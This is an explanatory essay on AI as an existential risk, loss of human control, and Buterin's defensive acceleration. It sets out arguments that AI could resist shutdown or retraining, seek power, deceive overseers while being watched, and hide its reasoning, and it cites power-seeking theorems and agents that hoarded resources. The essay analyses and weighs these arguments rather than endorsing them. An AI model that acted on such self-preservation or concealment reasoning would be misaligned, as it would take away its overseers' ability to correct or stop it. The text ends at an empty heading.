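# Loss of human control to advanced AI as an existential risk, and defensive acceleration as a response

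## What do existential risk, loss of control and defensive acceleration mean?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will kill all humans or permanently end human control over the future. Scientists, company founders and governments now publicly disagree about this risk, including how AI compares with earlier dangerous technologies and how to respond. One proposed response is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which the programmer Vitalik Buterin set out in November 2023. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, instead of slowing technology as a whole. Many of the terms used in this debate are older than current AI systems, and some still have no agreed meaning.

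### Existential risk and its neighbours

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) classified dangers by their scope (how many people they affect) and their intensity (how badly each person suffers). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or live with it, but a terminal harm kills them or cripples them irreversibly. Examples of terminal harms are death or life imprisonment for a person, and genocide or permanent enslavement for a people. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that it threatens to wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

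Bostrom restated the definition in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, adding that the extinction must be premature and that the potential at stake must be for desirable development. The word "desirable" matters a good deal for AI, because whether a world of healthy, comfortable people who no longer decide anything counts as an existential disaster depends on what one thinks a good future contains.

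Whether something counts as an existential risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could rule it out then. By the same reasoning, a person can call superintelligent AI an existential risk without believing that disaster is likely, or even being sure that it is possible.

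Applied to AI, the definition separates three outcomes. Humans might die out. They might survive but lose the ability to steer their own future, which is called disempowerment and is irreversible if they cannot regain that ability. Or they might suffer a catastrophe and rebuild. Only extinction and irreversible disempowerment are existential outcomes, because humanity recovers from the third outcome, however many people die. Bostrom's examples of endurable global disasters include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would also fall short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

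Bostrom's 2002 paper already counted survival without power as a form of existential disaster. Of its four classes of disaster, only "bangs" consist of sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but its potential is permanently thwarted. Public discussion of AI tends to focus on extinction, perhaps because it is easier to picture.

### Superintelligence, misalignment and control

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, but it can only play chess. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage over people in designing drugs, finding flaws in software and planning a political campaign.

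An AI system is misaligned when its aims in practice differ from those that its makers or users intended. Similarly, if a call centre wants satisfied callers but pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, some staff will soon start hanging up on difficult customers. Bostrom gave an extreme example in 2002, in which people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Neither case requires malice, but the call centre's managers can still change the bonus scheme, while the people in Bostrom's example have no such power over the superintelligence.

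Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the literature and found no agreed definition. Definitions differ on whether control can be regained. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a loss of control can be recoverable. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, refers to systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is far broader and includes an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, as many faulty chatbots have.

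If "loss of control" covers both a disobedient chatbot and the end of humanity, officials may raise false alarms over small failures and then stop listening to warnings. Stix and colleagues therefore propose three degrees, based on how many people an event harms, how badly, and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" is harmful or inconvenient but fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. The scheme is useful for emergency planners, but it has no clear place for a future in which people survive but no longer govern. The researchers excluded such disempowerment as too uncertain for their method, although much of the present dispute is about it.

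*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) first distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. A plan for containment and recovery can help only in the first kind of case. The paper divides these cases into accidents that arise from a system's structure and contests with an adversary, such as a rogue AI. Unlike a team shutting down a malfunctioning power-grid controller, a team facing an adversary has to worry about active resistance.

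The International AI Safety Report, an expert review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, distinguishes passive from active loss of control, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recounts. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions to AI because competitors are doing so or because they trust its judgement. In the active form, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. The extreme of the active form is a takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against the will of humans. The review's 2026 edition still treats loss of control as a hypothesised risk, according to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals.

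The offence–defence balance, a term from military thought, describes how hard and costly it is to attack in a given field compared with defending. A modest lock keeps most burglars out of a house, which favours the defender. E-mail fraud favours the attacker, because a swindler can send a million messages for almost nothing and every recipient has to spot the trick. Bostrom already doubted in 2002 that defence would always keep pace. One of his examples was a virus that Australian researchers had accidentally made while trying to develop a contraceptive for mice. It killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones.

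### Andreessen, Buterin and the three pictures

These ideas had circulated for two decades when two essays in the autumn of 2023 set them against a general defence of technology. In October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources and better technology. In his view, everything good depends on growth, and only technology can sustain it, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He argued that more technology can solve any material problem, citing the Green Revolution as the answer to starvation and vaccines as the answer to pandemics. He described AI as a universal problem solver and argued that slowing it down would lead to deaths. He called deaths that could have been prevented by an AI that was kept from existing "a form of murder".

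Andreessen's manifesto does not discuss misaligned AI at length. He listed "existential risk", along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics", as names for a six-decade campaign of demoralisation. He also flatly denied that loss of control can happen, writing that humans "will always be the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". The history of technology gives this claim some support, because no earlier tool has made its own plans. For the same reason, that history is a doubtful guide to AI that might make its own plans.

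Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum (a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central owner), replied on 27 November with *My techno-optimism* (2023), in which he conceded a great deal. A chart of life expectancy over the past century shows dips for the world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward, but the overall rise is far larger. Even a decade of delay, he wrote, would have an incredibly high cost. In *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, a column for the magazine *Fortune*, Roberts (2023) noted that Buterin endorsed much of the manifesto, including its complaint that overzealous regulation had held back biotechnology.

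Buterin disagreed with Andreessen about the direction of technology. He argued that some technologies make the world better more reliably than others, and some reduce the harm that others do, but that the pursuit of profit alone will not select for them. He also made AI an exception to his general optimism. Andreessen had described humanity as "the apex predator", but Buterin feared that AI could become the new apex species. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and produces a podcast, he said that AI might be comparable to the printing press and five centuries of inventions that people resented and then benefited from, or to the much rarer events in which a more capable species replaced a weaker one, often unkindly. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that both comparisons could plausibly apply, Buterin agreed. He said that AI had so far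 been a tool, but that the direction of the trend worried him.

The essay opens with three variations on a popular internet drawing of a boy at a fork in the road. For opponents of technology, safety is behind the boy and a dark castle is ahead, so he should go no further. For accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, a bear is chasing him along a single road to a bright castle and will catch him if he slows down. In Buterin's own picture, the bear is still behind him but several paths lie ahead, some good and some bad, so he has to keep moving and choose among them.

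The third picture works well as a reply to Andreessen because it keeps the urgency and differs only in showing that not every road leads to the same place. It is less helpful on AI because it assumes that the traveller can tell the roads apart in advance and can turn back after a wrong step, or at least choose again at the next fork. Loss of control would take away that freedom. Someone who wants to halt only superintelligence work might also ask how much of the danger represented by the bear would remain if medicine, energy and every other field carried on as before.

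Defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", is Buterin's version of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of speeding up or slowing down everything. Buterin adds the political condition that the defences should not depend on concentrated power. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and the fields he has in mind include protection against pandemics, computer security and tools for judging contested information. The condition about power helps explain why, as 80,000 Hours reported, people eager to speed AI up and people frightened of it both praised his essay. Buterin said this was because he had taken seriously both the fear that AI might kill everyone and the fear that an organisation powerful enough to prevent this might become an inescapable tyranny.

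### Two questions that come apart

People who agree on whether AI threatens humanity in a way that no earlier technology did can still disagree on whether building defences would counter the threat.

A person who believes that a misaligned superintelligence could end human history may expect little from better vaccines and safer software, because an opponent with far greater abilities would look for whatever the defenders had missed. That person will probably want to stop the dangerous work instead. Someone else may regard AI as one more powerful tool, dangerous mainly because it gives human criminals better equipment. Defence is the obvious policy for this person, and it doesn't require a belief in superintelligence. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes Buterin's remark that d/acc would hold up even if the worries about AI proved largely unfounded. Nielsen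 was unsure how far superior ability brings control, and pointed out that chess computers are vastly better than any human player but show no sign of taking over the world championship.

Andreessen comes close to answering no to both questions, because he sees no special threat and trusts markets to produce whatever protection people need. Buterin answers yes to the first, but his answer to the second is more qualified than the name of his programme suggests. His essay discusses superintelligence in a separate section, after the list of defences, and the "happy path" it offers there is for humans to merge with AI.

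Defence can count as an answer without preventing every disaster. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* gives a more exact test, which is whether societies are resilient enough to stop an AI system from gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. Such an advantage would make some losses of control impossible to reverse. If it were out of reach, the same event would be extremely damaging, but people could still fight it and recover. In Bostrom's terms, the defences would have turned a terminal harm into an endurable one.

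## How do societies usually survive dangerous technologies, and when would that fail?

Societies have made most dangerous technologies safer by learning from disasters they survived. A product or a factory hurts people, someone works out why, and a law or a better product reduces the harm. Two environmental cases show that this process can work well but slowly.

### Ozone and smog

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that screens the Earth from ultraviolet rays. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty against such chemicals, and every country eventually ratified it. The chemical company Du Pont had argued for years that substitutes were technically impossible, but shortly after the signing it announced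 that it had some, as *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) recounts.

Countries have since phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to the trade magazine Meteorological Technology International. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Full recovery would therefore take almost eighty years from the treaty. New research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) suggests that emissions from chemical feedstocks and space debris could delay it by up to a decade.

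The substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, don't deplete the ozone layer, but some of them warm the climate thousands of times more per molecule than carbon dioxide. Governments then had to amend the treaty to phase down hydrofluorocarbons too, which the WMO expects will avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

The harm from smog was easy to see. In London in 1952, thousands or even tens of thousands of people fell ill or died in a fog of coal smoke. A government committee blamed the cheap, dirty coal burned in homes and found that even switching to better coal would help a great deal. According to Scientific American, the government at first ignored this advice because Britain was still struggling to recover from the war. In the American steel town of Donora, a smog that lasted for days made 6,000 people ill and killed 20. The mill there closed in the 1960s, but *'We've done it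 before'* attributes the closure to economic forces, so a clean-up doesn't always mean that a society learned from the harm.

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin sums up such cases by saying that version N of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that version N+1 fixes. He adds that the fix never comes by itself. London's air had been even worse in the late nineteenth century, when people put up with it, and the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to restore it. He is partly answering Andreessen's faith in markets. The pattern is also a reason for hope about AI, provided that AI leaves time for a version N+1.

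### What a repair needs

Repairs of this kind depend on survivors, visible harm, enough time to act, and a hazard that does not resist the repair. London met all four conditions. Nearly everyone in the city survived the smog, everyone could see it, the government could delay without losing the chance to act, and coal smoke could not resist regulation.

A technology's harms can be hard to see. Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) notes that the inventors of asbestos, DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs all meant to help people. Critics were largely ignored because the benefits looked large and the harms were easy to dispute, and millions suffered. Even a known harm needs constant measurement. The 2025 ozone hole was among the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Scientists at the US agencies NOAA and NASA traced its size to unusual weather,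 though the size alone might have suggested that the treaty was failing. One of them estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels were still what they were in 2000 (NOAA, 2026). That judgement relies on decades of balloon launches and instrument readings. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track the recovery is now disappearing.

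Societies need time to defend themselves because, as Nielsen observes, new threats often call for a coordinated response by the whole of society, and institutions move more slowly than technology. Taking eighty years to repair the ozone layer was acceptable because the damage also built up slowly.

Du Pont resisted the rules protecting the ozone layer, but it wanted to sell refrigerants, and it changed its product once the law made the old one unsaleable. Some researchers expect that advanced AI, unlike the chlorine that damaged the ozone layer, would notice attempts to fix the problem and work against them, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down.

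### Thirty quiet years

Suppose, for illustration, that a technology carries a 2% chance of disaster every year, and that each year's risk is independent of the others. The chance of getting through thirty years without a disaster is 0.98^30, or about 55%, which leaves about a 45% chance of at least one disaster in that time.

Disasters become rarer if people survive each one and learn enough from it to halve the yearly risk, though the losses may still be terrible. If the average wait for the first disaster is 50 years, it is another 100 for the second and another 200 for the third.

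A society can't learn from its first disaster if it never recovers from it. If the risk of such a disaster stays at 2% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 13%, and for two centuries it is less than 2%. Only acting before anything has gone wrong can improve these odds. Halving the risk to 1% at the outset would raise the chance of thirty safe years from 55% to 74%, but the people who funded the precautions could never prove that they had prevented a disaster.

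A long period without disaster is weak evidence that a technology is safe. If the yearly risk of disaster were 0.1%, thirty years would pass without one 97% of the time, compared with 55% if the risk were 2%. Thirty years without disaster therefore favour the lower figure by less than two to one, even though the higher risk is twenty times as large. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but even with a 2% yearly risk, there would be about a one in five chance of going that long without nuclear war. Nielsen thinks people who regard the nuclear threat as over have mistaken a pause for an ending, and notes that on at least two occasions a single person's decision stopped a full-scale exchange.

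Societies can learn from such near misses, and from small disasters, without suffering a catastrophe. People can also calculate in advance, as physicists did when they correctly predicted that the first atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere. But for Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, physicists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would not add to the yield. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nielsen is glad that the physicists were wrong about the lithium and not about the atmosphere. Prediction can substitute for experience, but predictions can be wrong, and an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to correct the mistake.

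### Four hazards compared

Buterin argues for treating AI separately largely because it might leave no survivors. Climate change, an artificial pandemic or a nuclear war could do immense harm, he says, but many islands of civilisation would remain to rebuild. If a superintelligent AI turned against humans, he doubts that even people on Mars would be safe. The table extends this comparison to the other conditions. Its last row describes a hostile superintelligence, which nobody has yet built.

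| Hazard | Would people survive? | How fast is it? | Does the hazard adapt? | Can people switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably, in many regions | Hours for the attacks, years for the after-effects | The weapons do not, but the enemies who hold them do | Leaders can stop a war, but cannot call back a missile in flight |
| Engineered pandemic | Probably, especially in isolated places | Weeks to months | The germ mutates without a plan, but an attacker could release another | No, but vaccines and quarantine can end it |
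| Climate change | Yes, even in pessimistic scenarios | Decades | No | Only slowly, by cutting emissions |
| Hostile superintelligence | Disputed; possibly nobody | Unknown | Yes, and deliberately | Perhaps not, if it foresees the attempt |

Some of these entries are open to argument. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed bombs salted with cobalt and calculated that a small number could make the world uninhabitable. Nobody is known to have built one, and Nielsen doubts that they would be as destructive as Szilard thought. Climate change looks mild in this table, but its slowness makes people less likely to act. Scientific American contrasts it with smog and acid rain, which people cleaned up because they could see the damage near home. The effects of greenhouse gases are often invisible amid normal variations in the weather.

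The entry on survivors of an AI takeover is the most disputed. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* reports an objection common in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise. The forecasters said that killing nearly every human is extremely difficult because large populations live in remote and harsh places that a nuclear or biological strike might not reach. An AI might also see no point in hunting down people who posed no threat to it.

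This is a reasonable objection to predictions of extinction, but it gives less reason to expect that societies could repair the damage afterwards. The AI might leave the survivors alone only as long as they did not start to rebuild civilisation, and the side effects of its other activities could still harm them. Survivors of a nuclear war would face hunger, cold and ruined cities, but they would not need anyone's permission to recover. If an AI tolerated a few villages because they were powerless, the villagers would have no prospect of recovering, so their disempowerment would be irreversible.

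### The vulnerable world

AI might oppose efforts to fix what goes wrong, which seems to be its greatest difference from the other hazards discussed so far. But a technology with no mind of its own could also make repair impossible. Bostrom argues this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

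The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which roughly describes the world today, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone abhors. Countries also have no reliable way to ensure that they cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Finally, people have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

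"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something equally bad, such as world output falling by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is far below an existential catastrophe. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His best-known example is "easy nukes". Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. If it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, the secret would have come out sooner or later. Millions of people could then have destroyed a city, and some would have done it, for ideology, ransom or curiosity. Survivors would have known exactly what had gone wrong, but this would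 hardly have helped them, because they could not have got rid of the materials, and physicists would have rediscovered the method even if it had been forgotten.

The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm a single attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably escape. But if they could instead spend that year making a germ that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

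Powerful states can cause another type of disaster, "safe first strike", even if nobody involved is mad. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because missile submarines were so hard to find, and this gave each side less reason to strike first. If someone had invented an easy way to track the submarines, each side might have expected to escape fairly lightly by striking first, and mutual fear could have pushed both towards war.

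In "worse global warming", many people together cause damage that no single person or state could. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing would warm the planet by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C. Each person would still gain from carrying on, and the warming might stay small until it was too late. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment sets off a reaction that converts the planet into a different form of matter. Analysis suggests that the chance of this is negligible, but the analysis might contain an error like the one behind Castle Bravo, and the reaction would come without warning and leave nobody alive to correct the error.

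The pattern fails at a different point in each of these examples. After the first "easy nukes" explosion, the harm is visible and there are plenty of survivors, but there is no practical fix. In "safe first strike", everyone may understand the danger in advance and still feel compelled to act. Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable, because the degree of vulnerability changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. Bioengineering has since made it plausible for smaller groups to cause world-changing destruction.

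### What AI would add

Nielsen treats loss of control as a special case of the vulnerable world, with superintelligence itself as the black ball. But he worries more that superintelligence would find other black balls, such as cheap and simple recipes for ending humanity. In that case the AI might be perfectly obedient, and the danger would come from the people who asked for the recipes. Competitive pressure also affects other dangerous technologies. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten years to find out whether it would happen. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

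Speed, hidden flaws, rivalry between developers and the impossibility of un-inventing the technology are therefore each shared by AI and at least one other hazard, real or imagined. But the other hazards cannot plan. A germ cannot look for survivors, and a warming atmosphere cannot falsify temperature readings. A hostile superintelligence might do both, which would undermine every condition for repair at once.

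Human enemies also plan, and societies have often survived them. But human enemies are about as clever as their victims, depend on other humans to fight for them, and usually want survivors to rule. Less equal contests have gone worse for the weaker side. Bostrom points out that although no civilisation seems to have been destroyed by its own inventions, the ships and weapons that Europeans took across the oceans were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. The technology of *Homo sapiens* probably also helped to wipe out the Neanderthals. These precedents are relevant to AI only if AI systems would have aims that conflict with human ones and the means to pursue them.

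## Why might a superintelligent AI escape human control?

The argument that advanced AI would have both aims that conflict with human ones and the means to pursue them has five steps. First, AI can become far more capable than people. Second, capable AI will pursue goals. Third, training does not guarantee that these are the goals its developers intended. Fourth, almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown. Fifth, a sufficiently capable system would succeed in doing so.

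People who take all five steps seriously still disagree widely about how likely the conclusion is. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem for two decades, regard it as close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* sets out the reasoning.

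### Beyond human ability

A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at a few hundred metres a second. Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that a computer's clock runs about ten million times faster and that light carries signals about a million times faster. The philosopher Leonard Dung adds that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. A developer who could train a very capable system could therefore probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once.

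MIRI expects AI to pass through the range of human ability quickly, because it has done so before. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and after three days was far better than any human.

But Go is a poor model for most work. One commenter on *The Problem* suggested softening its wording to say that people usually remain competitive for a few years after AI reaches professional level. A critic replied that this would substantially complicate the argument that AI would take over. The critic is right, because several years alongside AI about as good as a human engineer would give people time to study it and use it to protect themselves.

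Carlsmith's version of the argument survives this objection because it does not rely on a sudden jump in capability or on AI that is better at everything. It requires only that AI outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Part of this has already happened. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos as equal to a nation-state's.

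### Systems that pursue goals

Stockfish, the strongest chess program, presumably has no feelings about winning. But if an opponent blocks one of its plans, it finds another, and it keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. In this argument, pursuing a goal means only that a system keeps adjusting its actions to bring about a particular result.

MIRI argues that solving long problems is essentially the same as pursuing goals. An AI that runs an engineering project for a year will meet obstacles nobody listed in advance, and it will finish only if it keeps finding ways around them. Such an AI would treat a person who tries to stop the project as another obstacle.

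Carlsmith adds that a dangerous system would need what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that the world model it plans with predicts fairly accurately what would happen if it gained or lost power. A system without it might never recognize that being switched off would lower its chances of success. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which turns Carlsmith's premises into claims that researchers can check, lists a further precondition, that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

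It may be possible to do without AI agents that plan, but this looks less likely now than it did in 2021. One program could design a drug, another could plan the trials and a third could write up the results, with people making the decisions in between. Carlsmith took this possibility seriously in 2021, and it is the main reason he put the chance of strong incentives to build planning agents at 80% rather than higher. But each human decision takes time and money, and AI companies openly compete to remove it. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex became able during 2025 to automate software tasks that take hours.

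### What training selects for

Engineers train an AI by scoring the output of a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly changing the numbers in whatever direction improves the score. This selects for behaviour that scores well, but the engineers do not write goals into the AI. Suppose one system's goal is to help its users, another's is to get a high score, and a third's is unrelated to either, but the third has learned that helpful answers keep its trainers from changing it. If all three behave alike during training, they get the same score.

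Researchers distinguish two ways that training can give an AI the wrong aims. Developers may reward the wrong thing, which is a failure of "outer alignment". When people rate an AI's answers, for example, they tend to favour flattery, so the AI learns to flatter. Developers may also reward the right thing and still get a system with some other aim, which is a failure of "inner alignment". MIRI considers this the more basic problem and illustrates it with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who had more surviving descendants, but instead of a desire for exactly that, it gave people, among other things, a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led to good nutrition until people invented junk food. The comparison is limited because evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can look for such failures and correct them.

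A superintelligent AI would probably understand what its makers wanted, but it could understand their goal without sharing it. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a system of almost any ability could, in principle, have almost any ultimate aim. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not lead it to conclude that it should win. Dung similarly argues that an AI could write excellent papers on ethics without any motivation to act on them.

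Some philosophers think that intelligence and good values tend to develop together, as they seem to in children. The orthogonality thesis does not rule this out, because it is only the claim that high intelligence can in principle be combined with bad goals. High intelligence might still go with decent goals in most of the systems that people build, so the thesis implies that intelligence does not guarantee safety, but not that misalignment is likely.

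How likely a superintelligent AI is to escape human control depends mostly on how well training works, and there is a good case for optimism. Developers select hard against visible misbehaviour, and current models usually do what people ask. A safe AI also doesn't have to share every human value. Carlsmith points out that a house-cleaning robot doesn't need information about its owner's politics. A safe AI only has to avoid seizing power in the situations it actually encounters, and he thinks it is more likely than not that building one won't be much harder than building a system that looks safe but isn't.

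MIRI replies that an AI's good behaviour under observation is weak evidence that it is safe. Nobody would watch a candidate for high office play a board game to judge whether they might abuse power. A trained tiger avoids certain acts because it associates them with the whip, not because it cares about its trainer's life. Punishing an AI for suspicious reasoning may also teach it to hide that reasoning.

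These comparisons show how tests could miss a hidden aim, but they are not evidence that one exists. Carlsmith regards deception as a fairly specific behaviour, because the system would have to care about what happens after its training, expect to gain enough from release, and avoid detection by people looking for it.

### Why almost any goal makes power useful

Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. People might die, but engineers could find the fault and fix it. The danger would be different in kind if the AI broke into other computers to improve its planning, or stopped the engineers from taking it off the grid. Carlsmith thinks most of the existential risk comes from such attempts to gain or keep power.

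A superintelligent AI might resist human control because of instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims help with so many final aims that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described the idea in 2008, and Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012. One such aim is staying in operation, because a system that has been switched off achieves nothing. Others are acquiring resources, developing better technology and improving one's own reasoning. Another, less obvious, aim is keeping one's goals unchanged. If an AI's goal is to cure malaria and its owners plan to retrain it to sell advertising, retraining would mean fewer cures, which is a bad outcome judged by the AI's current goal.

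Even very simple AI systems can learn to take control of resources without being directly rewarded for it. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb over. The hiders then learned to grab the ramp first and lock it away, although they had no use for it. Carlsmith treats this result cautiously because it is unclear how far the players were planning and nobody was trying to discourage them from hoarding. Yudkowsky and colleagues can now cite real agents that coordinated in 2026 to acquire resources and internet access.

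Critics often object that humans are intelligent, yet most show no interest in ruling the world. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. People are also restrained by laws, by their scruples, and by others of roughly equal ability. A superintelligence would have no human equals, and whether it had scruples would depend on its training.

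A better objection is that training might produce planners that never consider seizing power, much as most people never consider murdering a rival. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible and would be very good news. But such a system would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help, and then ignore this every time. The comparison with murder also offers limited reassurance, because murder would defeat most people's own purposes, and people who live where violence benefits them probably consider it more often.

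### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some AI researchers suspect that this concern merely projects human ambition onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines the question in a mathematical setting that contains nothing human. An agent moves among a finite number of situations, or states, and can take certain actions in each. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the agent as much reward as possible.

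They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, across many different reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here, s is the agent's current state and R is a reward function. V\* is the largest total reward the agent can expect under R, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

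Having more options gives an agent more power, whatever it turns out to want. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever can expect a reward of 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, and one that can choose among ten can expect 10/11.

The main theorems concern what an optimal agent would do. If an agent could end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to those states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of these assignments. In the other three quarters, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown. With a thousand possible end states, it will avoid shutdown in 99.9% of assignments.

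Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, suppose the lasting outcomes available after one choice include a copy of those available after another. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, ignoring its usual scoring. When a ghost would immediately kill a player who moved left, going another way is optimal for most reward functions, because a live player can still reach thousands of different outcomes.

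This is a good answer to the charge of projecting human instincts, but it depends on strict conditions. The theorems cover optimal agents in finite worlds they can fully observe, while real AI systems see only part of their surroundings and are rarely optimal. "Most" also means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally, but developers do not choose rewards at random. A developer who rewards an AI for shutting down on request has deliberately picked one of the unusual arrangements. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they have no formal account of when an agent that seeks power would disempower others.

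The theorems also describe only which actions would earn the most reward, and a real trained network may end up pursuing something other than its reward, which is known as the inner alignment problem. The theorems therefore support the argument that an AI might resist its owners, but nobody can use them to calculate how likely a particular AI is to do so.

### Could such a system win?

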